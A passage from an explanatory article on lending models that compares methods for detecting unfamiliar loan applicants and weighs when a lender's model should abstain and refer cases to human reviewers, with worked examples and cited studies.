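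Range checks flag an application when any input falls outside limits set from the training data. They are easy to run, and anyone can see why they flagged an application. They catch an applicant whose income of 300,000 is far above the past maximum of 120,000, and they also catch someone who earns 30,000 but typed an extra zero. But one typing error in the training data can push a limit so high that it never flags anyone. The lender can instead set limits that exclude the most extreme 1 percent of values for each input, but this causes more false alarms as the number of inputs grows. With 20 unrelated inputs, about 18 percent of ordinary applicants would fall outside at least one limit.

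These rules miss B. Suppose the lender standardises each input by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts B's income at +2 and the length of her credit history at −2. Suppose also that the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 among past borrowers, which is probably higher than a real lender would find but makes the arithmetic clear. Another applicant, at (+2, +2), has the same high income and a long history. If the limits are 3 standard deviations either side of the average, both applicants pass.

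The lender could write a rule for this combination, but someone would have to think of it in advance, and 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an applicant is from the average borrower, taking into account which inputs normally rise and fall together. For two standardised inputs x and y with correlation ρ, it is the square root of

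D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the applicant with a long history, this gives

D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 ≈ 4.4, so D ≈ 2.1

and for B it gives

D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so D ≈ 6.3

Both applicants have an ordinary straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average. If past borrowers follow a normal distribution, about 11 percent of them are at least as far from the average as the first applicant by Mahalanobis distance, but only about two in a billion are as far as B. With any sensible threshold, the detector flags B and passes the first applicant.

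With more inputs, the Mahalanobis distance calculation uses all their variances and correlations. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, a 2026 paper on recognising users' requests, notes that the method works well when the dataset is large enough, and most lenders have enough data.

A more serious problem is that the distance treats past borrowers as a single cluster. If a lender has mostly served students and pensioners, a 45-year-old applicant gets a very low score because they are close to the average age, even though the lender has had hardly any borrowers of that age.

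Adding inputs can also hide an unusual combination. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.8, so that B's D² is 16. If the lender sets its threshold at 9.2, which 1 percent of past borrowers exceed, it will flag her. If it then adds 18 uncorrelated inputs, and B is one standard deviation from the average on each, her D² rises to 34. But the 1 percent threshold rises to 37.6, so the lender no longer flags her.

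### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new applicant to the k-th most similar past borrower. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) explains that a large distance suggests the training data cover that region sparsely. This solves the problem of the 45-year-old because the detector measures distance to similar past borrowers rather than to the average.

It also works for B. If the lender has 10,000 past borrowers who follow the pattern above, the tenth-nearest borrower will typically be about 0.1 standard deviations from the applicant at (+2, +2) and about 1.6 from B.

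If k is small, an applicant can look familiar even when the lender has too few similar loans to estimate a default rate precisely. Suppose the lender has 15 past borrowers just like B and sets k to 10. B will look familiar, but if one of those 15 defaulted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's default rate runs from about 0.2 to 32 percent. It would make more sense to set k to the number of similar loans the lender would want before trusting a default rate, which might be 200 or more.

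How similar two applications appear also depends on how the lender scales the inputs. If the lender measures income in dollars and credit history in years, income determines almost the whole distance between applications unless both are standardised. But standardising gives an irrelevant input as much influence as an important one, so irrelevant inputs hide unusual combinations here too.

### Isolation forests

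An isolation forest splits past borrowers at random until each one is alone. Each tree picks a random input and a random value within that input's range, divides the borrowers into those above and those below that value, and repeats this within each group. Cases that take fewer splits to isolate count as more unusual (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*). A case's score is its average number of splits over all the trees. *MOOD* (2026) uses the default settings of 100 trees, each built from a sample of up to 256 cases.

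A tree can isolate applicant B in two splits, first separating people with high incomes and then those with short histories. The other applicant usually takes more splits to isolate because she has more neighbours. With 20 inputs, though, most splits use inputs on which B is ordinary, so the difference in the number of splits is smaller.

The small samples make the method fast, but they also make its scores depend on how rare a group is, not on how many cases the lender has. About 60 percent of 256-loan samples would include none of the 200 borrowers with irregular foreign income among 100,000 past loans, so the forest will tend to flag new applicants from this group. If the lender had 10 million loans, including 20,000 from the group, it would have plenty of evidence about these applicants, but the forest would give them much the same score.

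### A classifier that separates new applications from old ones

The lender can also label past borrowers 0 and recent applicants 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the two sets are the same size, the classifier's ideal output for an applicant with inputs x is

q(x) = new share / (new share + old share)

where the shares are how common such applicants are in each set. If people like B made up 0.01 percent of past borrowers and make up 1 percent of recent applicants, q is 99 percent. If they are equally rare in both, q is 50 percent and B looks perfectly ordinary. The method thus detects what has become more common, which makes it good for monitoring a population but unreliable for judging a single applicant. If B is the only one of her kind among 5,000 recent applications, the classifier also has almost nothing to learn from.

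To get around this, the lender can invent unfamiliar applicants. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) describes a detector that draws artificial cases from a normal distribution with the real data's average and twice its standard deviation for each input. If it draws the inputs independently, the artificial cases lack the link between income and history. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and artificial cases would then give the applicant at (+2, +2) a 34 percent chance of being artificial and B almost 100 percent. With many inputs, however, the artificial cases are spread thinly over an enormous space, and most look nothing like a real applicant.

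Researchers disagree about how well such training generalises to new kinds of case. Diers and Pigorsch trained a classifier to separate familiar images from photographs of food, and report that it also detected other kinds of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes. This suggests that training a lender's model on applications from unusual students won't necessarily help it recognise an unusual application from a pensioner.

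### Scores from the credit model's own outputs

The scores that take the least computation need no second model. One of these, the maximum-probability score, flags a case as unfamiliar when the model's most likely outcome has a low probability. In lending, this score, like entropy, mostly flags the applicants with the highest probabilities of default, and applicant A appears the most familiar of all.

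The energy score is meant to keep information that probabilities throw away. A neural network for lending can produce one score for default, s₁, and one for repayment, s₂. The PD depends only on the difference between them, while the energy is

E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂)

and a higher energy counts as more unfamiliar. But training also depends only on the difference, so the network could add any amount to both scores without changing a single PD. The following table applies the formula to A's logistic regression, fixing one of the two scores at zero.

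| Applicant's income | PD | Energy if s₂ is zero | Energy if s₁ is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 13.0% | −0.14 | −2.04 |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | −0.08 | −2.58 |
| 300,000 (Applicant A) | 0.005% | −0.00005 | −10.0 |

A ranks as the most unfamiliar of the three in one column and the most familiar in the other, although the PDs are identical. In a large network the two scores may carry some extra information, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble is a better use of model outputs, though it has the weaknesses already described.

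### How researchers test detectors

To test a detector, researchers choose which cases to count as familiar and which as unfamiliar. They usually report the detection AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a random familiar one. They may also set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar cases, and count how many familiar ones it flags by mistake.

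The false-alarm rate often makes a detector look much worse than its AUC does. If familiar and unfamiliar cases both have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 flags 43 percent of familiar cases when it is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Readers also need to check which group the 95 percent refers to. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar cases pass, and report how many unfamiliar cases also pass.

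Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared 17 detectors on 14 tabular datasets covering subjects such as hand gestures, dementia and forest cover. In each dataset they withheld one outcome class to use as the unfamiliar cases. The familiar test cases belonged to known classes but came from people, places or periods that the model hadn't seen. A good detector should therefore accept a new person making a known gesture and flag an unknown gesture. The table shows some of the results, including how the detection AUC changed when they split the data at random, as most studies do.

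| Detector | AUC, new people or periods | AUC, random split | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.566 | 0.676 | 68% |
| Energy | 0.580 | 0.677 | 68% |
| Isolation forest | 0.705 | 0.713 | 65% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.712 | 0.738 | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.742 | 0.786 | 59% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.818 | 0.865 | 50% |

Even the best method flagged half of the familiar cases. Methods based on the model's own outputs did worst. On one table, maximum probability had an AUC of 0.131, so the model was usually more confident about the unknown class than about the known ones. On the gesture data, the model's median confidence was 98 percent for known gestures by people it had seen, 76 percent for the unknown gesture, and 51 percent for known gestures by new people.

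Wu and colleagues improve on the standard methods by removing one group of people at a time from the data and scoring that group against the rest. They then adjust the scores for how unfamiliar a new person normally looks. A lender could do the same with employers, regions or sales channels to avoid flagging everyone from a new branch. The researchers' figures don't carry over to lending, because they only used tables with at least three outcome classes, and a loan model typically has two.

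A tester can also make almost any detector look good or bad by choosing which unfamiliar cases to test it on. Range rules will score close to 1 if the cases are applications with an extra zero in the income field, but will do no better than guessing if they are people like B. In the hospital tests, detectors recognised newborns easily but hardly recognised emergency admissions at all.

Larger collections of test data help, but researchers still have to choose which cases to include. *MacrOData* (2026) provides 2,446 tabular datasets, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. It separates 790 datasets whose anomalies are meaningful in the real world from 856 that contain only statistical outliers, since a detector could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

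*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single score satisfying a mild condition can detect every change in the population, because some changes leave the distribution of scores exactly the same. For example, applicants at (+2, +2) and (−2, −2) have the same Mahalanobis distance. If applicants of the first kind replaced all those of the second, the distribution of distances would not change.

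Jaziri and colleagues combine several measures to detect unfamiliar cases. For tabular data, they use a model that adds noise to a case and tries to restore it. They then measure the size of the restoration error and whether the inputs keep their order relative to each other. They included the second measure because unfamiliar cases often break the relations between inputs without causing large errors on any of them. On a selection of anomaly-detection datasets, the combination had a slightly higher average AUC (0.86) than the size of the error alone (0.84).

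### A two-stage test on credit records

Dangxing Chen tested a detector that uses an ensemble of neural networks in *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (2022), using real credit records from the Kaggle competition Give Me Some Credit. The records contain ten inputs, such as age, monthly income and the number of late payments, and show whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind. Chen removed records with missing values, which also removed some of the people a detector would be most useful for.

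The test imitated a lender that refuses risky applicants:

1. Chen trained one network on three-quarters of the data and treated everyone to whom it gave a PD above 50 percent as refused. This was about 2 percent of people.
2. He trained ten small networks on the remaining borrowers, with different random starting points.
3. He applied these networks to the other quarter of the data and flagged anyone for whom the variance of the ten PDs exceeded 0.001, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points.

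The detector flagged 5.4 percent of the test set, including 96.2 percent of the people the first network would have refused, so it must also have flagged about 3.5 percent of everyone else. At half the variance threshold, it flagged everyone the first network would have refused, though Chen doesn't say how many others it then flagged.

This result is impressive, but the unfamiliar cases were easy to detect. The withheld people had the highest predicted risk, and many probably had long strings of late payments, far outside the usual range. The threshold also makes high-risk people easier to flag. If the networks' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3, their PDs vary by about 7.5 percentage points around a PD of 50 percent but only 1.4 points around a PD of 5 percent. The applicant with the 5 percent PD isn't flagged, although the log-odds vary just as much for both applicants. Flagging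 high PDs alone might have worked nearly as well, but Chen doesn't test this.

The second stage tries to decide flagged cases using common-sense rules about credit, such as that more late payments should never lower an applicant's probability of default (PD). If the networks' predictions differ for an applicant with 15 serious late payments, the software searches for a hypothetical applicant who has fewer late payments but an otherwise identical record, and for whom the predictions are similar. The real applicant's PD should be at least as high as the hypothetical applicant's.

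One borrower in the data was 34 years old and had been 90 days late 15 times, compared with an average of 0.21 times. Reducing that count from 15 to 5 brought the variance down to the threshold and gave a probability of default (PD) of 61.2 percent, so Chen considers it safe to refuse him. Another borrower was 53, had no late payments, and had 58 open loans and credit lines, 54 of them secured on property. The software found no useful lower limit for her PD, because having more loans doesn't always make a person riskier. Chen suggests asking her why she has so many.

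The method flagged 3 percent of people when applied to the whole dataset. How many of them remained undecided depended on the probability of default at which the lender refuses applicants.

| Lender refuses above a PD of | Share of flagged people left undecided |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 33.4% |
| 20% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 9.6% |

With a cut-off of 10 percent, only 0.3 percent of all applicants would need human review. But a lower limit on the PD can justify refusing an applicant, not approving one, so the lender achieves this figure by automatically refusing about nine in ten unfamiliar applicants. Chen doesn't report how many of these applicants defaulted, though the dataset contains their outcomes. The second stage seems reasonable for people with many missed payments, but it doesn't help a good applicant with an unusual record.

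In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) looked for small, tight clusters in financial transaction data, expecting a new type of fraud to produce a group of similar payments. Experts judged two of the resulting patterns to be fraudulent or suspicious, which exposed hundreds of fraudulent transactions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is evidence that unfamiliar patterns can matter in practice, but it doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many new frauds the data contained. The method also can't detect a single strange payment outside any cluster.

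### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the most popular detectors are wrong in principle. These detectors use the outputs or internal values of a classifier trained only on familiar cases. Training teaches the classifier to separate the classes in its data, but doesn't require it to keep information that would reveal a new kind of case.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy and was then shown dogs. The network's last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could have learned how dogs differ from cats, but this would not have helped it with its task.

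A lending network could fail to detect an out-of-distribution applicant if all its past borrowers had domestic credit records. An input for foreign records would have been useless in training, so the network may ignore it. The network could then compute the same features for an applicant with foreign records as for a local applicant with a short credit history.

Li and colleagues tested whether a better distance formula would help by training another classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets, because the features don't contain the necessary information. In other cases, the features contain the information, but among many irrelevant numbers. Choosing the most useful directions in the features raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 points on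 average. However, the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

The argument against output scores is that being unsure which class a case belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any known class. A model may be unsure how to label a photograph of several objects even when its training data contain many such photographs. It may also be sure about an image unlike any in its training data. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

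For lenders, the objection is strongest against detectors built from a credit model's internal features or outputs, because the credit model may have discarded information the detector needs. A Mahalanobis distance calculated directly from the application form avoids this problem, though irrelevant inputs can still make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues found no clear advantage for either approach. Nearest neighbours did better with the raw inputs than with the model's internal features (0.742 against 0.675), but the Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse (0.712 against 0.736).

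Another possible solution is a generative model, which estimates how common each combination of inputs is, written p(x). Li and colleagues object that this is also the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case comes from another population increases with the ratio

p(x | other population) / p(x)

and p(x) alone doesn't determine it. In their example, familiar cases follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution around 2. A perfect model of the familiar cases treats −2 and +2 as equally strange, which gives a detection AUC of about 0.86. An absurd model that places the familiar cases far to the left treats higher values as stranger, and its AUC is about 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real images, where making a model of the features less accurate steadily improved detection.

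The value of p(x) also depends on the scale used for each input. Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 120,000. If the lender uses the logarithm of income instead, the density at the top of the range becomes six times the density at the bottom, so low earners look unusual even though the applicants are the same.

### When unfamiliarity predicts error

These objections matter less to a lender because Li and colleagues want to know whether a case comes from a different population, while a lender mostly wants to know whether it can trust a PD. The lender's evidence about B is weak whether or not she comes from a different population, so a rough measure of how many similar borrowers it has is useful even if it can't identify her population.

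A detector can be useful if the model's errors are larger among the cases it flags, and a lender can test this on past loans. Suppose the lender sets aside 20,000 loans and ranks them by how unfamiliar the detector rates them. Among the 1,000 most unfamiliar, the model predicts 60 defaults and 90 occur, while its predictions for the rest are about right. Chance would typically move the count by only 7 or 8, so the detector has found a group whose predicted probabilities of default (PDs) are too low. If the model were equally accurate in both groups, the flags wouldn't help the lender decide which PDs to distrust, however high the detector's AUC. The test can't cover types of borrower missing from the 20,000 loans.

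*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on image classifiers by how well their scores ranked unreliable predictions. Simple probability scores were best at finding mistakes on familiar kinds of images. For unfamiliar images, the best detector depended on the type of network and how different the images were, so a lender shouldn't choose a detector just because it performed best in someone else's comparison.

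Probability scores that work well elsewhere are also less useful in lending. If a model gives borrowers an accurate 40 percent probability of default and predicts that they will repay, it will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Ranking these cases as doubtful identifies risky borrowers rather than bad estimates. *LOCUS* (2026) argues that measures of uncertainty are only loosely linked to the loss a prediction causes, and proposes predicting the loss itself. This is closer to what lenders care about, but a model of losses also learns from past cases, so it can have the same gaps as the credit model.

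Even a good detector's flags will not always match the model's actual errors. A nearest-neighbour detector may flag a retired surgeon who wants to borrow $500, though the model's low estimate of her probability of default is almost certainly right. Reviewing her application takes the lender some time and changes nothing. If the lender refuses her because of the flag, the detector has made the decision worse.

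The 200 workers at the factory that is about to close are the opposite case. Their applications have small Mahalanobis distances and thousands of close neighbours, so a detector does not flag them, but the model predicts 8 defaults where there may be 40. A detector that uses the same inputs as the model cannot distinguish these workers from other applicants with the same records. To identify them, the lender would have to record who employs them and find out that the factory is closing.

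## When to abstain and refer the case to a person

When a detector flags an application, the lender can act on the PD anyway, refuse the applicant, or abstain, which means leaving the case to a person or another procedure. The choice should depend on how much money is at stake and what a closer look could reveal.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a loan earns the lender 500 if the borrower repays and loses it 4,500 if she defaults. With a PD of p, the expected profit is

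500 × (1 − p) − 4,500 × p = 500 − 5,000p

which is above zero when p is below 10 percent.

Now suppose the lender can't tell whether a flagged applicant's PD is 4 or 25 percent, and considers both equally likely. Approving her earns an expected 300 if it is 4 percent and loses an expected 750 if it is 25 percent. At her average PD of 14.5 percent, the expected loss is 225, so a lender that has to decide at once should refuse her and earn nothing. A reviewer who could always find out the true PD would approve half of such applicants and earn the lender an average of 150 per application, so the lender should pay up to 150 for a perfect review.

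Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer identifies the true PD with probability q, the average profit per application, before the cost of the review, is

½ × [300q − 750(1 − q)] = 525q − 375

This is 45 if she is right 80 percent of the time, and negative if she is right less than about 71 percent of the time. If each review costs 60, she has to be right about 83 percent of the time to cover it. If she is right less often than that, the lender would do better to refuse everyone in this position.

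A review is worthwhile only if the range of plausible PDs crosses the cut-off and the reviewer can find evidence that narrows it. A wide range alone isn't enough. Expected profit is linear in the PD, so a lender that can't learn anything more should act on the average PD, however uncertain it is. For the retired surgeon who wants to borrow $500, every plausible PD is low, so the lender should ignore the flag. For Applicant A, the main doubt affecting the decision is whether she typed an extra zero, and one payslip can settle that.

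The source of the range also matters. If 4 of 40 similar past borrowers defaulted, a 95 percent confidence interval for the group's default rate runs from about 3 to 24 percent. Reading one applicant's bank statements can show the lender whether she looks safer than the rest of the group, but not what the group's default rate is.

Referring a case to a person can be worthwhile even when the data contain many similar cases. Take the 1,000 applicants with one new credit card, half with a 2 percent chance of default and half with 18 percent. With enough similar loans in the data, no detector should flag them, and at their average default probability of 10 percent the expected profit is zero. But a reviewer who could use their savings and job security to tell the two halves apart could approve only the safe half, earning the lender 400 on each safe applicant, or an average of 200 per application.

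### False alarms and the reviewers' workload

Most referred cases will be false alarms, because unfamiliar applicants are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 familiar ones, reviewers receive 95 unfamiliar cases and 495 familiar ones, so only 16 percent of the referred cases are unfamiliar. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate.

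| Familiar cases flagged | Total referrals | Unfamiliar cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 194 | 49% |
| 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 50% | 5,045 | 2% |

The last row is plausible. When Wu and colleagues set the best detector in their comparison to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar cases, it also flagged half of the familiar ones, although their data didn't include loans.

At 60 per review, 590 referrals cost 35,400. If perfect reviews gain 150 on each of the 95 unfamiliar applicants and nothing on the rest, they bring in 14,250. The lender can reduce the number of reviews by having software check each flagged applicant and referring only those whose plausible PDs fall on both sides of the cut-off. If that leaves 80 unfamiliar and 60 familiar applicants, the cost falls to 8,400 and the possible gain to 12,000, so the reviews can pay for themselves if they are accurate enough.

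The lender could instead raise the detector's threshold until its reviewers can handle the queue, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar applicants. The threshold would also depend on how many reviewers the lender employs.

### Selective classification

Selective classification is the standard way to let a model abstain. It adds a rule g to an ordinary classifier, where g(x) is 1 if the system decides the case and 0 if it abstains. Researchers then measure two quantities:

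share decided = average of g(x) over all cases

selective risk = average error over the cases with g(x) = 1

Researchers call the share of cases the model decides "coverage", which is unrelated to how well the training data cover an applicant. A lender can fix that share and minimise the selective risk, which is the average loss on the cases the model decides, or it can assign a cost to each error and each referral and minimise the total.

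*A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) proposes a method that works with any model that produces probabilities. It measures confidence as the larger of the probability of default (PD) and one minus the PD, and abstains when confidence is below a threshold. To decide 75 percent of cases, it sets the threshold near the 25th percentile of confidence. Because a model tends to be too confident about cases it trained on, the method calculates confidence for each fifth of the training data using a model trained on the other four-fifths. It then trains the final model on all the training data.

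They tested the method with boosted trees on six credit datasets. The table compares targets of deciding 99 percent and 75 percent of cases. The last three rows are anonymised loan datasets that record defaults over different periods.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 99% target | Share decided, 75% target | Accuracy, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 89.9% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 94.2% | 74.8% | 98.1% |
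| Credit card customers | 81.4% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Loans, six months | 86.3% | 68.2% | 90.4% |
| Loans, two months | 98.2% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| Loans, three months | 81.6% | 76.9% | 88.3% |

Abstaining raised accuracy in every dataset, but it sometimes required many reviews to catch few errors. Only 2 percent of borrowers in the two-month data defaulted, so a model that predicts that everyone repays is about 98 percent accurate. Per 10,000 applications, abstaining sent about 3,800 to review, and the model was wrong on only about 100 of those.

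The share of cases that the model decided also missed its 75 percent target in three datasets. A lender that staffed for 2,500 reviews per 10,000 applications would have received 3,800 with the two-month data. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that the threshold was hard to estimate in the six-month and two-month data because defaults were rare. Distribution shift is another possible cause. They tested on later loans wherever the data included dates, and all three large misses occurred in those datasets. The two datasets that they split at random came within a percentage point of the target. Neural networks designed to abstain weren't reliably better. One of them, with the same target, decided more than 99 percent of the card customers and every LendingClub loan.

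The bigger problem for unfamiliar applicants is that confidence is measured by the maximum-probability score, which mostly flags applicants with high PDs and would flag Applicant A last. A lender could instead refer applicants whose PDs are close to its own cut-off, which would make better use of reviewers' time but still miss A. To catch her, the lender has to base g on a separate measure of unfamiliarity.

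### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of outcomes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The lender sets aside some completed loans for calibration, say 999 that the model hasn't trained on, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each loan, it calculates one minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. A borrower with a PD of 4 percent scores 0.04 if she repaid and 0.96 if she defaulted.
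2. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th lowest as the threshold.
3. For a new applicant, it calculates the score that each possible outcome would have, and keeps the outcomes whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

If the new loan comes from the same population as the 999, the set then contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90 percent. This is because the new loan's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but a bad model gives less informative sets.

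This version is nearly useless when defaults are rare, because a system can meet the guarantee by always answering "will repay". The lender can fix this by calculating one threshold from past defaulters and another from past repayers, which gives a 90 percent guarantee for each group. Suppose 90 percent of past defaulters had a PD of at least 3 percent, and 90 percent of past repayers had a PD of at most 12 percent. A new applicant below 3 percent then gets "will repay", one above 12 percent gets "will default", and anyone in between gets both answers, which is a natural signal to abstain.

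The procedure amounts to two cut-offs on the PD, so it doesn't protect unusual applicants. A's PD of 0.005 percent gives her the single answer "will repay". The guarantee is an average over all applicants, so it can hold even when the sets are wrong for every member of a group that makes up 0.2 percent of applications. De Melo Costa and colleagues used sets of this kind when they found low success rates in their worst groups.

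The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, every ordering of the new and calibration cases together must be equally likely. Lenders often violate this condition because their calibration loans include only people they approved, and the economy may have changed since those loans were made. In the payment-holiday example, thresholds from earlier loans would have been wrong for people with clean records.

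If only the mix of applicants has changed, the lender can correct for it by reweighting the calibration loans to represent new applicants, as in reject inference. The new applicant also gets a weight, which represents her unknown outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration loans with a weight of 1 each. If Applicant B's weight is 200, she accounts for 17 percent of the total weight. This exceeds the 10 percent error rate the method allows, so it has to give both answers for her. If her weight is 50, she accounts for 5 percent, and a threshold based on the calibration loans determines which answers are in her set.

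If the calibration data contain nobody like B, calculating her weight means dividing by zero. A lender may still get a finite number by estimating the weights with a model, but that estimate relies on loans to people unlike her. The guarantee then no longer holds, because it requires every kind of new applicant to have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

### Whether people decide better than the model

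Referral makes sense only if a person, or whatever procedure replaces the model, does better on the referred cases, which can't be assumed. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised comparison in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 percent more profit than human underwriting, with default rates 6.8 percent lower. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human underwriters did worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. The gap was also larger where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

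A lender that sends its difficult cases to people may therefore be sending them to the worse decision-maker. But a complex loan isn't necessarily unfamiliar to the algorithm. A large car lender will have made thousands of risky loans, so its algorithm had plenty to learn from. Thin credit files are a different situation, and the presentation slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research in which people could consider more nuanced information in those cases.

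In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people can adjust a model's recommendation. They studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The credit platform Credit2B used a neural network to give these companies a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the limit. The slider started at the model's figure and came with instructions to use it for "expertise and private information". None of the companies knew they were in an experiment.

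The gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent grew by 18 percent more among companies with the slider than in the control group. The companies with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, so they didn't lend more in total, but they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, the share of their credit that went from current to 1–30 days late fell by 13 percent more than in the control group, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors.

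The improvement came from very opaque customers, meaning private companies with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media, and it made payment worse where several lenders competed for a customer. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders accepted the extra risk to win sales, and orders did grow by 68 percent more in the companies with the slider. That figure is hard to take at face value because the order data come partly from customers' own projections.

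This is the best evidence that human judgement can add something where a model has little information, but it has several limits. Outcomes cover only two months, and a business that pays ten days late is far from default. The researchers didn't register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The control group could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. The biggest difference from consumer lending is that a supplier may know a customer from orders, visits and phone calls, while a bank employee who opens B's application has never heard of her.

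Two newer studies also suggest that the benefit depends on what reviewers know and how they work. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, as they might if officers earned a bonus for each loan. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations. Neither study looked separately at applicants unlike those in the model's training data, so they don't establish whether people do better on such cases.

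A lender can test its reviewers without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, by comparing profit per application and counting each refusal as zero. In the example where the PD is 4 or 25 percent, the model refuses everyone, so the lender earns nothing. Reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time earn 45 per application before costs, but individual results vary so much that it would take about 1,900 reviews for this gain to be twice its standard error. At 95 unfamiliar cases per 10,000 applications, the test would need about 200,000 applications, which is feasible for a large online lender but not for a small bank.

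### Anchoring and extra evidence

People who see a number before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the model gives B a PD of 15 percent, and a reviewer would estimate 3 percent from B's documents alone. If the reviewer gives the two figures equal weight, the result is 9 percent and the reviewer approves the loan. If the reviewer gives the model's figure twice as much weight, the result is 11 percent and the reviewer refuses it. Anchoring can therefore lead the reviewer to refuse B because of the 15 percent, even though the lender referred the case because it had no reason to trust that figure.

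In the experiment, the slider started at the model's figure, which may have led lenders to make smaller adjustments than their knowledge justified, though Costello and colleagues didn't measure this. They did consider that lenders might read a wide slider as a sign that the model was unsure, and their results were similar when they accounted for the slider's range.

When a lender refers a case as unfamiliar, it seems better to tell the reviewer why and have her record an estimate before she sees the score. Hiding the score on familiar cases would probably do harm, because the score contains real evidence in those cases. The car-lending results are a reason not to let people ignore the score there.

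A reviewer with the same inputs as the model has little to add. For B, she would need an employment contract, statements from a foreign bank and perhaps a foreign credit report. For someone with a single new card, proof of savings and regular rent payments would help. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, has rules for such cases. Its *Selling Guide* (2019) required 12 consecutive months of rental history, which applicants could document with cancelled cheques, bank statements or copies of money orders. The more recent *Documentation and Assessment of a Nontraditional Credit History* (2024) also covers references from creditors, bank accounts and remittance statements.

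The lender should record this evidence in a form that its next model can use. If reviewers approve only newcomers with excellent foreign records, but the database shows only a high income and a short history, the next model will learn that everyone with that combination is safe. This is the same problem as in the case of the employee who checked court records.

### Fannie Mae's "Out of Scope" result

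Mortgage lenders already use software that can flag a case it is unable to assess. Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter (DU), evaluates the risk that a borrower will fall seriously behind and returns a recommendation, which can be "Out of Scope". According to *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, a copy of the rules on Homebuyer.com dated April 2009, this result means that DU can't underwrite the particular product, mortgage or borrower, and the lender must underwrite the loan manually. The contents list of the current guide, shown alongside Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), still has a topic for this result, separate from the one for "Refer with Caution". Separating the two results is good design, because a lender needs to know whether an applicant looks risky or the software can't assess her.

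"Out of Scope" works more like an eligibility rule than a statistical detector. It can catch loan types that DU doesn't handle, but there is no reason to expect it to catch an ordinary loan to a borrower with a rare combination of inputs.

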